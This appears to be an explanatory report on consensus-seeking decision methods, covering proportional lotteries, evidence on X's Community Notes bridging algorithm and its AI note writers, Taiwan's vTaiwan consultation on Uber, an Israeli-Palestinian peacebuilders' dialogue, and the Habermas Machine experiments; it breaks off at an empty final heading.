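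Losing a single important decision by bad luck is much harder to accept than losing one of many everyday ones. Heitzig and Simmons give the example of newlyweds, who would hardly toss a coin to decide who rules the household but might toss one for everyday choices. Over 100 separate lotteries between the same two camps, the camp of 45 would win 45 on average and usually between 35 and 55, but in a single lottery it wins everything or nothing. Even over many decisions, the results balance out only if the decisions are about equally important. A minority that wins mostly on trivial matters but loses the decision that affects its livelihood has not received its share. Heitzig and colleagues therefore recommend the rules for frequent decisions with modest stakes and exclude large, infrequent elections of representatives.

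Proportional power also extends to people with extreme aims. A group with 1 percent of the voters can secure a 1 percent chance for its favorite by refusing every compromise. If it does so in 100 decisions, it has about a 63 percent chance of winning at least once. Heitzig and colleagues accept that no option on the ballot may violate basic rights, so someone has to screen the options first. *Some chance for consensus* also suggests requiring a minimum level of support before an option can enter the lottery. This would exclude fringe proposals, but it would also take away the smallest groups' share of power.

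Whoever writes the ballot also influences the result, because a group can't agree on a compromise that nobody has proposed. A reader made this point in reply to *Announcing vodle, a web app for consensus-aiming collective decisions*, which introduced an online tool that runs MaxParC. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research released a basic version in June 2022 and describes the tool as giving a majority of 51 percent only 51 percent of the power. Participants set their ratings with sliders and can see whether their conditions are currently met, which may make the rule easier to use than its definition suggests. Experience with real groups would be better evidence than simulations or games between strangers.

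A group dividing a budget or the seats of a parliament can use the same rules without a lottery by turning each option's probability of winning into its share. If camps of 55 and 45 voters reject every compromise, their own parties would get 55 and 45 percent of the seats, while a party that both camps rated highly enough could get all of them. This removes the element of chance, but it works only for things that can be divided, which excludes decisions such as whether to build a bridge.

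## What changed when Community Notes gave up majority rule?

After Twitter moved Community Notes from a supermajority rule to a bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022, contributors split less cleanly into two camps but rated each other's notes more harshly. It is uncertain how much of this change in behavior the algorithm caused. The algorithm left more notes unresolved than the old rule would have. There is better evidence that people share a post less once a note appears on it, though most of the sharing has usually happened by then.

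### Before and after the switch

The old rule marked a note as helpful if at least 84 percent of its ratings were helpful, and as not helpful if at most 29 percent were. Bertani and colleagues compared the last eight months under this rule with the first seven months under the bridging algorithm. Their sample has 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors, but the contributor total double-counts anyone who was active in both periods.

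They measured polarization in two ways. First, they fitted the Community Notes model to each period's ratings. Before the switch, the viewpoint factors of both contributors and notes formed two distinct peaks, which gradually became less pronounced afterwards. Contributors' average leniency and the notes' average bridging score did not change significantly.

The second measure, alignment, doesn't depend on the model. The researchers drew a network in which a tie from one contributor to another is positive if the first mostly liked the second's notes, and negative if the first mostly disliked them. They then divided the contributors into two camps with as few misfits as possible, where a misfit is a negative tie within a camp or a positive tie between camps. Alignment measures how far the number of misfits falls below the number expected if the positive and negative ties were shuffled at random.

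| Measure | Before | After | After, only contributors also active before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.740 | 0.649 | 0.620 |
| Negative ties | 32% | 39% | 45% |

An alignment of 0.740 means that the network had 26 percent as many misfits as a shuffled one, and 0.649 means that it had 35 percent. Contributors disapproved of each other's notes more often after the switch, but their camp predicted less accurately whose notes they disliked. The arrival of newcomers doesn't explain either change, since both were larger when newcomers were excluded.

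Bertani and colleagues also applied both rules to the notes from both periods. The bridging algorithm settled a smaller share of them, and since both rules judged the same notes, the difference must come from the rule itself. The share that the bridging algorithm settled grew after the switch.

To test quality, the researchers drew 80 notes at random from each period and asked ten people recruited online whether each note was helpful. A note's score was the percentage who said yes minus the percentage who said no. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, so the share of helpful verdicts rose from about 58 to 64 percent. This gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The study would have needed about 270 notes per period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

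The researchers sampled notes regardless of their status, so the test compares what contributors wrote in the two periods, not the notes displayed under each rule. Even a significant result would therefore not have shown that bridging selects better notes.

### Why the study can't prove cause

Every contributor moved to the new algorithm at once, so no group stayed under the old rule for comparison. Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't establish whether the new algorithm caused the changes they observed.

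Several other things changed at about the same time. Twitter announced the algorithm as part of an expansion of the programme, and the number of raters before filtering rose from 6,155 to 12,813. The model's filters kept 36 percent of raters in the first period and 17 percent in the second. One of these filters removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, which may have made the remaining raters look less polarized.

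The news also changed, as Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch. Andreou and Sirivianos later found that notes about the war divide raters strongly along a second axis, separate from left and right. If contributors turned from American politics to the war, their ratings would look less two-sided on a single scale even if nobody had become less partisan. Bertani and colleagues did not compare topics, so they did not test for this.

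The algorithm still plausibly had some effect, because contributors knew about it. Twitter told them in a banner in the rating form that majority rule no longer decided a note's status, and that notes needed agreement from people who had sometimes disagreed before. Twitter could have measured the effect properly by keeping a random selection of contributors under the old rule for a few months.

### Effects on beliefs

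Twitter ran randomized experiments on readers in December 2021 and April 2022. Wojcik and colleagues showed some survey respondents a potentially misleading post and others the same post with a note. In the December survey, notes chosen by matrix factorization made people 41 percent less likely to agree with the post's claim. Notes chosen by the 84 percent rule reduced agreement by 22 percent, the same as the average for all the notes tested. People also found the notes chosen by matrix factorization more helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

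This is the most direct comparison of the two rules, but it probably exaggerates the advantage of bridging. The team used the December survey, which covered only 38 notes, to choose between several algorithms, and the algorithm that does best in such a test usually does so partly by luck. In the April survey, which used 46 notes, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by 26 percent. Part of the decline in the effect since December may have another cause, since the April notes had to meet a lower standard than the one for publication. The paper gives no April figure for the old rule.

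Even with bridging, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to find the selected notes helpful (nearly 80 percent compared with close to half). But the notes' effect on agreement did not differ significantly between the parties.

Notes made people less likely to agree with a post's claim, but had no significant effect on whether they called the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that some readers think a post can get a fact wrong and still express a larger truth.

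### Effects on sharing

In another experiment, Twitter showed notes to some randomly chosen users and hid them from others. Those who saw a note were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the post.

A post's total reach could fall by more or less than this, because each repost exposes more people to it. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts from the spring of 2023, including 6,753 that received a displayed note. For each post with a displayed note, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without one that had followed the same course until the note appeared. They used the control's later course to estimate what would have happened without the note.

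| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% |

The second column is much lower because notes arrive late. The two repost figures imply that about three quarters of a post's reposts came before its note.

As a check, the researchers pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and found no effect during that hour. But the control posts all had proposed notes that failed to win enough agreement, so they may still differ from the other posts in ways that affect later sharing. The study also doesn't compare selection rules, so a note chosen by majority rule might reduce sharing just as much.

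### How many notes appear, and how late

Most Community Notes never appear on X. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, X displayed 10.0 percent of the 437,396 notes in a dataset covering November 2022 to July 2024. Of the displayed notes, 30.2 percent later disappeared, so 7 percent of the notes in the dataset stayed up. *Gaming Consensus* reports that, as of January 2025, 7.9 percent of all notes had helpful status, 4.0 percent were marked as not helpful, and 88.1 percent were unresolved.

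The rate seems to have been similar in June 2026. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, describe an AI system that writes notes for the programme. That month, the system produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of displayed ones, and about 9 percent of its attempts resulted in a displayed note. These figures imply that X displayed roughly 7 percent of all proposed notes.

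The share of notes that X displays varies widely between languages. In *Community Notes*, Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) examined 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025. X displayed 24.3 percent of the notes in Serbian, 7.8 percent of those in English and 5.8 percent of those in Polish. It displayed none in 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes.

*Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites the newest estimate of the delay, a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its note. On average, a post gets half of its reposts within 6.25 hours. Bertani and colleagues cite a mean delay of 26 hours, which is higher partly because a few very late notes raise a mean more than a median. Both delay estimates seem to rest mainly on data from before September 2025, when X first admitted AI note writers, so the current delay may be shorter.

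### Is bridging or a lack of ratings to blame?

The minimum number of ratings and the two thresholds both reduce the number of notes on display. Miller and colleagues report that 54 percent of unresolved notes have fewer than ten ratings, and ten is in effect the minimum for display. If 88 of every 100 notes are unresolved, as in January 2025, about 48 have too few ratings and about 40 have enough but fall between the thresholds.

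A different scoring formula would do little for the 48, because even a simple count is unreliable with so few ratings. The 40 are a rough upper limit on how many notes bridging itself keeps hidden. The true number must be lower, because some of these notes don't deserve to appear and the old rule would also have left many of them unresolved. That rule required 84 percent of ratings to be helpful, and only about 60 percent of all ratings on the platform are.

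Ratings are not scarce overall. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports about 184 million ratings on 2.2 million notes up to December 2025, an average of more than 80 per note. The ratings are very unevenly distributed across notes, so directing raters to neglected notes could help even without more contributors.

The two causes are also hard to separate because bridging needs more ratings than a simple count. According to *Gaming Consensus*, X requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, so a note can have many ratings but too few helpful ones from one side.

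Bridging probably withholds more accurate notes on divisive subjects than on others. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74 percent of accurate notes about election misinformation had not won enough agreement to appear. Some of those notes may have had too few ratings. Since X publishes its ratings, researchers could measure how many accurate and inaccurate notes bridging holds back by applying the old rule to recent notes and checking the ones it would add.

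### Do rewards for agreement discourage dissent?

In September 2022, Community Notes introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a score of 5 before they can write notes. Bertani and colleagues suggest the score could explain the rise in negative ratings, because pointing out a flaw takes less work than checking a source. But their study ended on 30 September 2022, so the score can explain little of the increase they found.

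Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that the score rewards people for guessing the outcome instead of giving their own opinion. This would particularly affect raters on the less numerous side of the viewpoint scale, who have more reason to expect that the outcome will go against them. The study compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022:

- The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained were closer to the center on average.
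- Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched a rater's viewpoint and how the rater judged it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.
- The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.
- The chance that a post's note would earn helpful status rose by about 9 points more on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones.

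Bertani and colleagues interpret a similar pattern from earlier in the year as a sign of declining partisanship. When viewpoints predict ratings less well, contributors may be judging notes more fairly, or they may be hiding what they think. Researchers can't tell which from the ratings alone. They could ask contributors for a second, private rating that doesn't affect their score, and see whether it differs from the public one.

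The timing also makes the cause hard to identify here. X made notes visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022, Elon Musk bought the company that month, and the standard for helpful notes became looser at around the same time. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their comparisons between topics descriptive and don't claim to identify the cause.

As an alternative, they propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are consistent with their own past behavior, so people who consistently disagree with the majority would keep their influence. In tests on past data, this reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28 percent and the mean error by 6 percent. But better predictions of ratings don't guarantee better notes, and someone who always rates carelessly in the same way can also be consistent.

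### Can organized groups manipulate the score?

A coordinated group can manipulate which notes are published, at least in simulations of the core model. The algorithm infers contributors' viewpoints only from their ratings, so the group can fake agreement between people who usually disagree. *Gaming Consensus*, by researchers at Stanford and X, used real data up to January 2025 to estimate that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. For the lowest-scoring quarter of notes, the figure was at most 1 percent, and no note that scored low enough to count as not helpful was vulnerable.

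These figures leave out X's other defenses. X looks for accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. In response to the study, it began to calculate a second score using only ratings it had requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note doesn't appear. This makes manipulation harder because a group can't choose which notes X will ask its members to rate.

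The paper explains why these defenses should help but doesn't measure how well they work together. Several of its authors work for X, so they could introduce the new defense before publishing the weakness. Stronger defenses can also delay or block good notes, which would add to the shortage described above.

People have tried to influence notes. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, investigated a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes and links to the investigation from its *AI Community Notes tracker*.

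Under majority rule, a group can get a note approved without disguising its views. If five of ten raters find a note helpful, one more helpful rating gives it a majority. The old 84 percent rule was harder to exploit, since the same note would have needed 22 more helpful ratings. But it made good notes easy to block. If 20 people had found a note helpful, four hostile ratings would have lowered its share to 83 percent and taken it down.

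Bridging therefore protects better against a large bloc that votes according to its real opinions than against a small, disciplined group that misrepresents its opinions. To sway the result, such a group needs more skill than it would under majority rule, but sometimes fewer votes.

### Adoption by other platforms

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop working with professional fact-checkers in the United States and use community notes instead. Its system, like X's, uses matrix factorization. TikTok and YouTube have introduced or tested similar programmes.

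Early reports on Meta's version are mixed. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that notes on Instagram covered 3 percent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. This suggests that notes don't simply replace the professionals' work, though it doesn't measure total coverage, because volunteers may choose different posts. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote in the United States since the change. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reports that the notes corrected politicians but that some of them weren't really fact checks.

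Replacing professional fact-checkers could also make the notes worse. Stewart and colleagues found that only 3.2 percent of notes on X cited a certified fact-checking organization. Of those, 12.7 percent earned helpful status, compared with 8.1 percent of other notes. Contributors may cite professionals mainly on claims that are easy to disprove, so the citation may not explain the difference. But most certified organizations have received money from Meta, and if they close, volunteers will lose a source that raters seem to trust.

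Another way to spread notes is to reuse them on other platforms. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that notes had corrected on X and found 140 of them on Bluesky, a smaller social network. Nearly half of the 916 matching posts appeared after X had published a note, so Bluesky could have displayed it immediately. The researchers built a system that matches notes to posts automatically, and 72.6 percent of its matches were correct.

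More than a quarter of the matches were therefore wrong, which is a high error rate for public corrections. Reuse also skips part of the bridging test. Contributors on X agreed that the note was helpful on a particular post, but nobody has asked Bluesky users, who may be divided over different issues.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, while human contributors still rate them. Miller and colleagues report that these systems helped raise the number of notes displayed per day by 86 percent over the following year. Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42 percent had only AI-written proposals and 30 percent had only human-written ones.

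X's Community Writer, the largest system, drafts notes with versions of the Grok language model, some trained on past ratings, and withdraws notes that get poor early ratings. As a result, its notes used only 22 percent of contributors' ratings but made up more than half of the notes displayed. This eases the shortage of ratings, though it doesn't give raters more time.

The Community Writer also skips posts on which a note is unlikely to succeed. Of all posts that earned a helpful note from a human, 73.4 percent appeared in the broadest feed available to it, but only 55.8 percent passed the screening there. Some of the rest can pass later, when more users ask for a note and the post moves to a narrower feed. In the next-broadest feed, 64.9 percent of all posts with a helpful human note passed, so looking only at the broadest feed overstates how many the system misses. If the missed posts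 are mostly on contested subjects, AI will add notes where agreement is easy and leave the harder cases to volunteers. Miller and colleagues observe that human notes often do well on fast-moving topics and those that require "nuanced awareness".

X's role as the main author is also a concern. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Contributors can still reject any note, and X has published the Community Writer's code. But contributors can only choose among the notes that someone proposes, so a company that writes half of the displayed notes has considerable influence over which claims are corrected.

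## Do these methods find agreement that people accept in public deliberation?

Participants in these processes often endorse shared statements by large margins, even when they began divided. It is mostly unknown whether people outside the process would endorse them, or whether participants still would a few months later. The evidence comes mainly from a Taiwanese consultation about Uber, a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, and British experiments in which a language model wrote statements for small groups.

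### Taiwan's consultation on Uber

vTaiwan is a consultation process that the civic technology community g0v built with the Taiwanese government after the Sunflower Movement, the 2014 protests in which students and activists occupied government buildings over a trade agreement with China. It combines face-to-face meetings with online tools, including Polis. In the summer of 2015, it took up the question of how to regulate Uber, which taxi drivers fiercely opposed.

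The Polis stage lasted about a month. According to Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 comments, which is about 27 votes each and 14 percent of the possible votes. Participants chose to take part, so their votes don't show what Taiwanese people in general thought. The introduction to the consultation, *UberX 自用車載客*, said the purpose was to find different groups and the opinions they shared, not to count people.

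Polis sorted the participants into a group that favored Uber and one, about twice as large, that opposed it. Seven comments nevertheless won almost universal approval, as MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports. They included calls for a fair regulatory regime, for the registration of private passenger vehicles, and for letting drivers join several fleets and platforms. Another popular comment asked the government to make the taxi industry match Uber's quality of service. It had 95 percent approval across the groups, according to *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*

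MIT Technology Review describes participants gradually refining their comments to win votes from the other camp. Moats and Tseng's record suggests that the organizers also contributed. A moderator entered ten comments before official voting began, including one saying that taxi and Uber drivers should be able to work for different companies. That comment closely matches one of the seven that nearly everyone approved, so the two camps may have agreed on that point from the start. Moderators also removed or reworded comments that were unclear or too long, or that contained several opinions.

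The division into two camps may owe something to the question, which asked whether Uber's service needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. Moats and Tseng point out that a yes-or-no question encourages a two-way split. Polis found four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two by the third, yet many comments had supporters in both of the final groups. (Moats and Tseng's diagrams show only positive votes, so they may understate the division, as the researchers acknowledge.)

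### What became law

The popular comments set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* lists what each side offered. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licenses and to review its liability insurance with the transport minister. A taxi drivers' association said it was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on agreed terms, and one taxi company promised better service if it were allowed to vary its prices with demand.

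In May 2016, the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. One of them, according to Audrey Tang, was that private cars dispatched through an app should be legal and need not be yellow, but only yellow taxis could pick people up on the street. Tang, a programmer, had helped to moderate the meeting and later became Taiwan's digital minister. From that July, new rules dropped the requirement that every taxi be yellow and allowed "high-end" app-based services that didn't undercut existing ones on price.

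The new rules didn't settle the dispute. In January 2017, the government raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport to NT$25 million, about US$820,000 (Taipei Times, 2017), and Uber suspended its service the next month. Uber returned in April after "constructive talks" with the authorities (Toh, 2017, *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*), now working with licensed car rental companies. In late 2019, the government effectively forced Uber to join a program created for taxis, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020). Uber said this was the second time it had changed its operating model under the government's guidance.

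Some of the agreement therefore became law, but the conflict over how Uber could operate continued for more than three years. The consultation may still have helped others. Tang later said that local cooperatives benefited more from the new law than Uber did.

### Why vTaiwan lost influence

vTaiwan's main weakness was that the government didn't have to act on its results. In the spring of 2016, about 450 people took part in a consultation on online alcohol sales, which officials, merchants and child-safety groups had failed to resolve. Within weeks, they agreed to limit sales to a few platforms, require payment by credit card, and have buyers collect their purchases at convenience stores. The government put these recommendations into a bill, but a new administration took office that year and withdrew all pending bills.

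By August 2018, vTaiwan had handled 26 cases, and 80 percent of them had led to "decisive government action", according to its website. But the government used the process only for issues connected with the digital economy, and critics thought it had missed the chance to test the process on pension and labor reform. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, later said that the platform hadn't been used for any major decision since 2018 and that legislators didn't take it seriously. Noveck quotes Hsu in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* and points to a similar problem in Madrid, where only one of the 28,000 proposals that residents submitted on the city's platform became policy.

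Join, a petition platform run by the Taiwanese government, became much more popular than vTaiwan, with nearly five million users by 2018 compared with about 200,000 participants. Petitions on Join aren't binding either, but if one gets more than 5,000 signatures, an agency that has agreed to take part must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects the proposal.

vTaiwan still exists on a smaller scale. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes it in 2025 as a volunteer project with five to seven active contributors, about 50 participants per event and no direct government support. Most participants are between 20 and 40 and well educated. The group discussed a new anti-fraud law in December 2024 and then submitted a proposal through Join, which passed the required threshold. Some members of the ruling party have shown interest in the results,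 but the organizers have no figures on how many policies they have influenced.

The volunteers now use language models to summarize the views of each opinion group, and participants vote on whether the summaries are accurate. This check is necessary because the models can change the meaning of what people say. In one case, the original Mandarin word could mean either an ordinary driver or someone who withdraws cash for criminals. A model replaced it with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused other participants.

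### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders tested whether people could find common ground during a war. It took place between April and July 2024 in partnership with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organizations. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* calls it a case study rather than research because the organizers had little opportunity to run controlled experiments.

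The organizers treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three sides. About 100 people took part in the first phase, in which each side met alone. Israeli Jews went first because the organizers thought the more powerful side should begin without reassurance from the others. Each side described its values, its hopes, and its "red lines", the words or actions that would prevent further dialogue.

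These early meetings dealt with a disagreement that could have ended the joint dialogue. One of the main Israeli red lines was against justifying the attack of October 7, 2023. People reviewing the results worried that this red line would also prevent anyone from explaining why the attack happened. They agreed that a justification claims an act was morally right, while an explanation only describes its causes, and that explanations were acceptable.

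About 120 people then took part in the joint phase, which had four steps:

1. Participants answered questions on Remesh and evaluated each other's answers. They could write in Hebrew, Arabic or English, and software translated the answers.
2. The organizers selected answers with high bridging scores, using both the minimum rule and the Community Notes algorithm.
3. A language model extracted the separate ideas from these answers and wrote a clear statement of each. Language experts and representatives of all sides reviewed the drafts.
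4. All participants were asked to vote on every statement and to rank the statements.

The first three steps rely on predicted votes and machine-written text, but the results of the last step contain no predictions or estimates. An earlier error could therefore produce a poor statement but couldn't make it look popular.

The table shows the five demands to world leaders and the five messages to people in the region. The priority rank comes from an instant-runoff count of participants' rankings, with each side weighted equally.

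| Statement | Lowest approval on any side | Priority rank |
|---|---|---|
| **Demands to world leaders** | | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 |
| Recognize both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 |
| International fund for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 3 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 4 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 |
| **Messages to people in the region** | | |
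| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| End the occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
| Recognize both peoples' right of self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

The organizers used a threshold in the second step to choose which answers to work from. The 90 percent for the demands and 84 percent for the messages are the lowest results of the final vote, not thresholds.

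Approval alone would have been a poor guide to what participants cared about. The minimum rule ranks the ceasefire and hostage release fourth among the five demands, behind the inclusion of civil society, but participants clearly considered it the most important. The organizers also scored each demand by giving it 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third, and so on, averaged so that each side counted equally. The ceasefire demand scored 0.88, and no other demand scored more than 0.33. Anyone who didn't rank it first could add at most half a point, so at least 76 percent must have ranked it first, on average across the three sides.

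These results apply to peacebuilders who volunteered for the dialogue, and the paper warns against treating them as the views of Israelis or Palestinians in general. The paper also leaves out much of what the dialogue produced. It reports only those statements from the joint phase that were intended for publication, and it gives no separate voting figures for each side, partly to keep people from using them to deepen divisions. Readers therefore can't easily tell how much the participants disagreed about other subjects.

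The Alliance planned to use the demands to lobby governments. The published vote took place at the end of the process, so it doesn't show whether participants still supported the statements as the war went on.

### Utilitarian and egalitarian choice among drafts

Polis and Remesh choose among comments that people have written. A language model can also write new statements based on everyone's opinions, which might help when no existing comment appeals to all sides. But a group still needs a rule for choosing among the model's drafts.

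Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tested several such rules. They asked small groups of people in the United Kingdom to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model used these opinions to write 16 drafts. A second model, called a reward model, predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft, and a rule combined the predictions for each draft into a group score.

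The rules were p-means, described earlier, but applied to each person's predicted agreement instead of each group's approval rate. They ranged from the average, which is the utilitarian rule, to the agreement of the least satisfied person. The product of everyone's agreement lies between these two.

Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the rules in people's average agreement with the chosen statements or in the agreement of the least satisfied person. They suggest that the utilitarian rule already chose statements that took minority views into account. If one of the 16 drafts is best both on average and for the least satisfied person, the choice of rule makes no difference. The choice would matter more if some drafts were much better for the majority and others much better for the minority. Errors in the predictions could also hide a difference between the rules.

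Participants rated the model's best statement above the best opinion by another member of their group 65 percent of the time. For 40.8 percent of the questions that initially divided a group, the model produced at least one statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The statements also depended on what people wrote. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement with the resulting statement was about half a point lower than the others' on a seven-point scale.

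### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, is a later version of this system. It acts as a mediator, communicating with each person privately and then proposing something the whole group might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants in total (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

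A typical group has five members, who don't talk to each other. Each writes an opinion, and a language model produces 16 drafts of a group statement. The reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. The system repeats this to produce several statements, which the members rank themselves. The same voting rule picks the winner from their rankings. Members write critiques of that statement, the system uses the critiques to produce revised versions, and the group votes again. Finally, each member says whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

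The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, such as x beating y and y beating z. The strength of a chain is the strength of its weakest victory. A statement wins if, for every rival, its strongest chain to the rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

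This is a majoritarian rule, although the system's purpose is to find common ground. For example, if three people would rate statement A at 7 out of 7 and statement B at 6, while two others would rate A at 2 and B at 5, A wins by three votes to two. But B has a higher average rating (5.6 versus 5.0) and a higher lowest rating (5 versus 2), so both the utilitarian and the most egalitarian of the rules that Bakker and colleagues tested would choose B.

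The Schulze method has practical advantages. It needs only rankings, so predicted scores don't have to mean the same thing for everyone. It also satisfies independence of clones, which means near-copies of a statement don't split its support. This is useful when one model writes 16 drafts that may closely resemble each other.

### Did the statements help groups agree?

Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for successful statements, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than professional mediators. The system's statements were longer, about 126 words compared with 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

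The critiques improved the statements. In three experiments, participants preferred the revised version 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into the critiques, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system ignored them when producing some of the statements. Participants still preferred the statements that incorporated the critiques.

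Tessler and colleagues also measured whether people moved closer together on the issue itself. Their index is the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so it is 20 for a group divided three to two and 100 for a unanimous one. The index rose by about 8 points on average. When one person in a group of five switches to the majority side, it rises by 40 points, so the average change equals one such switch in every five discussions.

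In a comparison experiment, people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and the index did not change, so reading other views was not enough to bring their views closer together. The researchers found a similar effect in the discussions where a human mediator's statement had beaten the system's, so the quality of the group statement may matter more than whether a machine wrote it.

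The researchers then worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organizes citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people representative of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met online in three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the questions.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
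|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit didn't change. The evidence for the last three shifts in the table is weaker than for the first two. The whole analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't planned it to test a specific prediction.

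This assembly is the best evidence here that agreement can extend beyond people who choose to join a political discussion, because the researchers selected a representative group. But the rest of the public didn't take part in the discussions or vote on the statements. Participants also heard no expert testimony, which a citizens' assembly normally includes. The researchers surveyed participants immediately before and after the sessions, so the changes may have been temporary.

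### How minority views fared

The Habermas Machine uses a majoritarian voting rule, but its group statements still reflected minority opinions. The researchers used a language tool to place each opinion and group statement on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with the proposal, and then estimated how much weight each side had in the statements. People in the minority made up 29 percent of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because they objected to the first version.

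A majority can choose only from the statements it is given, and the system seems to have written mostly compromises. On the scale, 96 percent of the statements fell within the range of the group's opinions. If a draft had given the majority everything it wanted, the voting rule would not have protected the minority.

The weights reflect the content of the text, and a statement can mention a minority's view without satisfying the people who hold it. The scale is also imprecise, since it explains only 41 percent of the variation in people's own ratings of the proposals. Independent readers thought the system's statements captured the majority's view better than human mediators' statements did, but saw no significant difference in whether the two included the minority's view.

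Opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Among discussions that began with some disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. The majority may have had better arguments, or people in the minority may have felt pressure to conform. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, though private participation probably reduces social pressure.

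Later critics have focused more on the purpose of the system than on its results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes an argument by Palomo Hernández that the choice of training data, objective and voting rule reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Choosing the Schulze method, for example, settles how much a majority can impose on a minority before anyone has written an opinion. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that treating disagreement as a technical problem can take the politics out of it and weaken the organizations that normally connect citizens with government.

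Another criticism is that people who never meet can't build relationships. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lose this benefit of meeting in person. The peacebuilders' dialogue partly avoided the problem by combining software with video calls and small meetings.

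*Habermolt* (2026) identifies a different limit: participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. Many more people could then take part, but a representative's approval only predicts what its user would accept. A final vote by the people themselves, like the one the peacebuilders held, would show how accurate those predictions were.

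### Do vague statements win?

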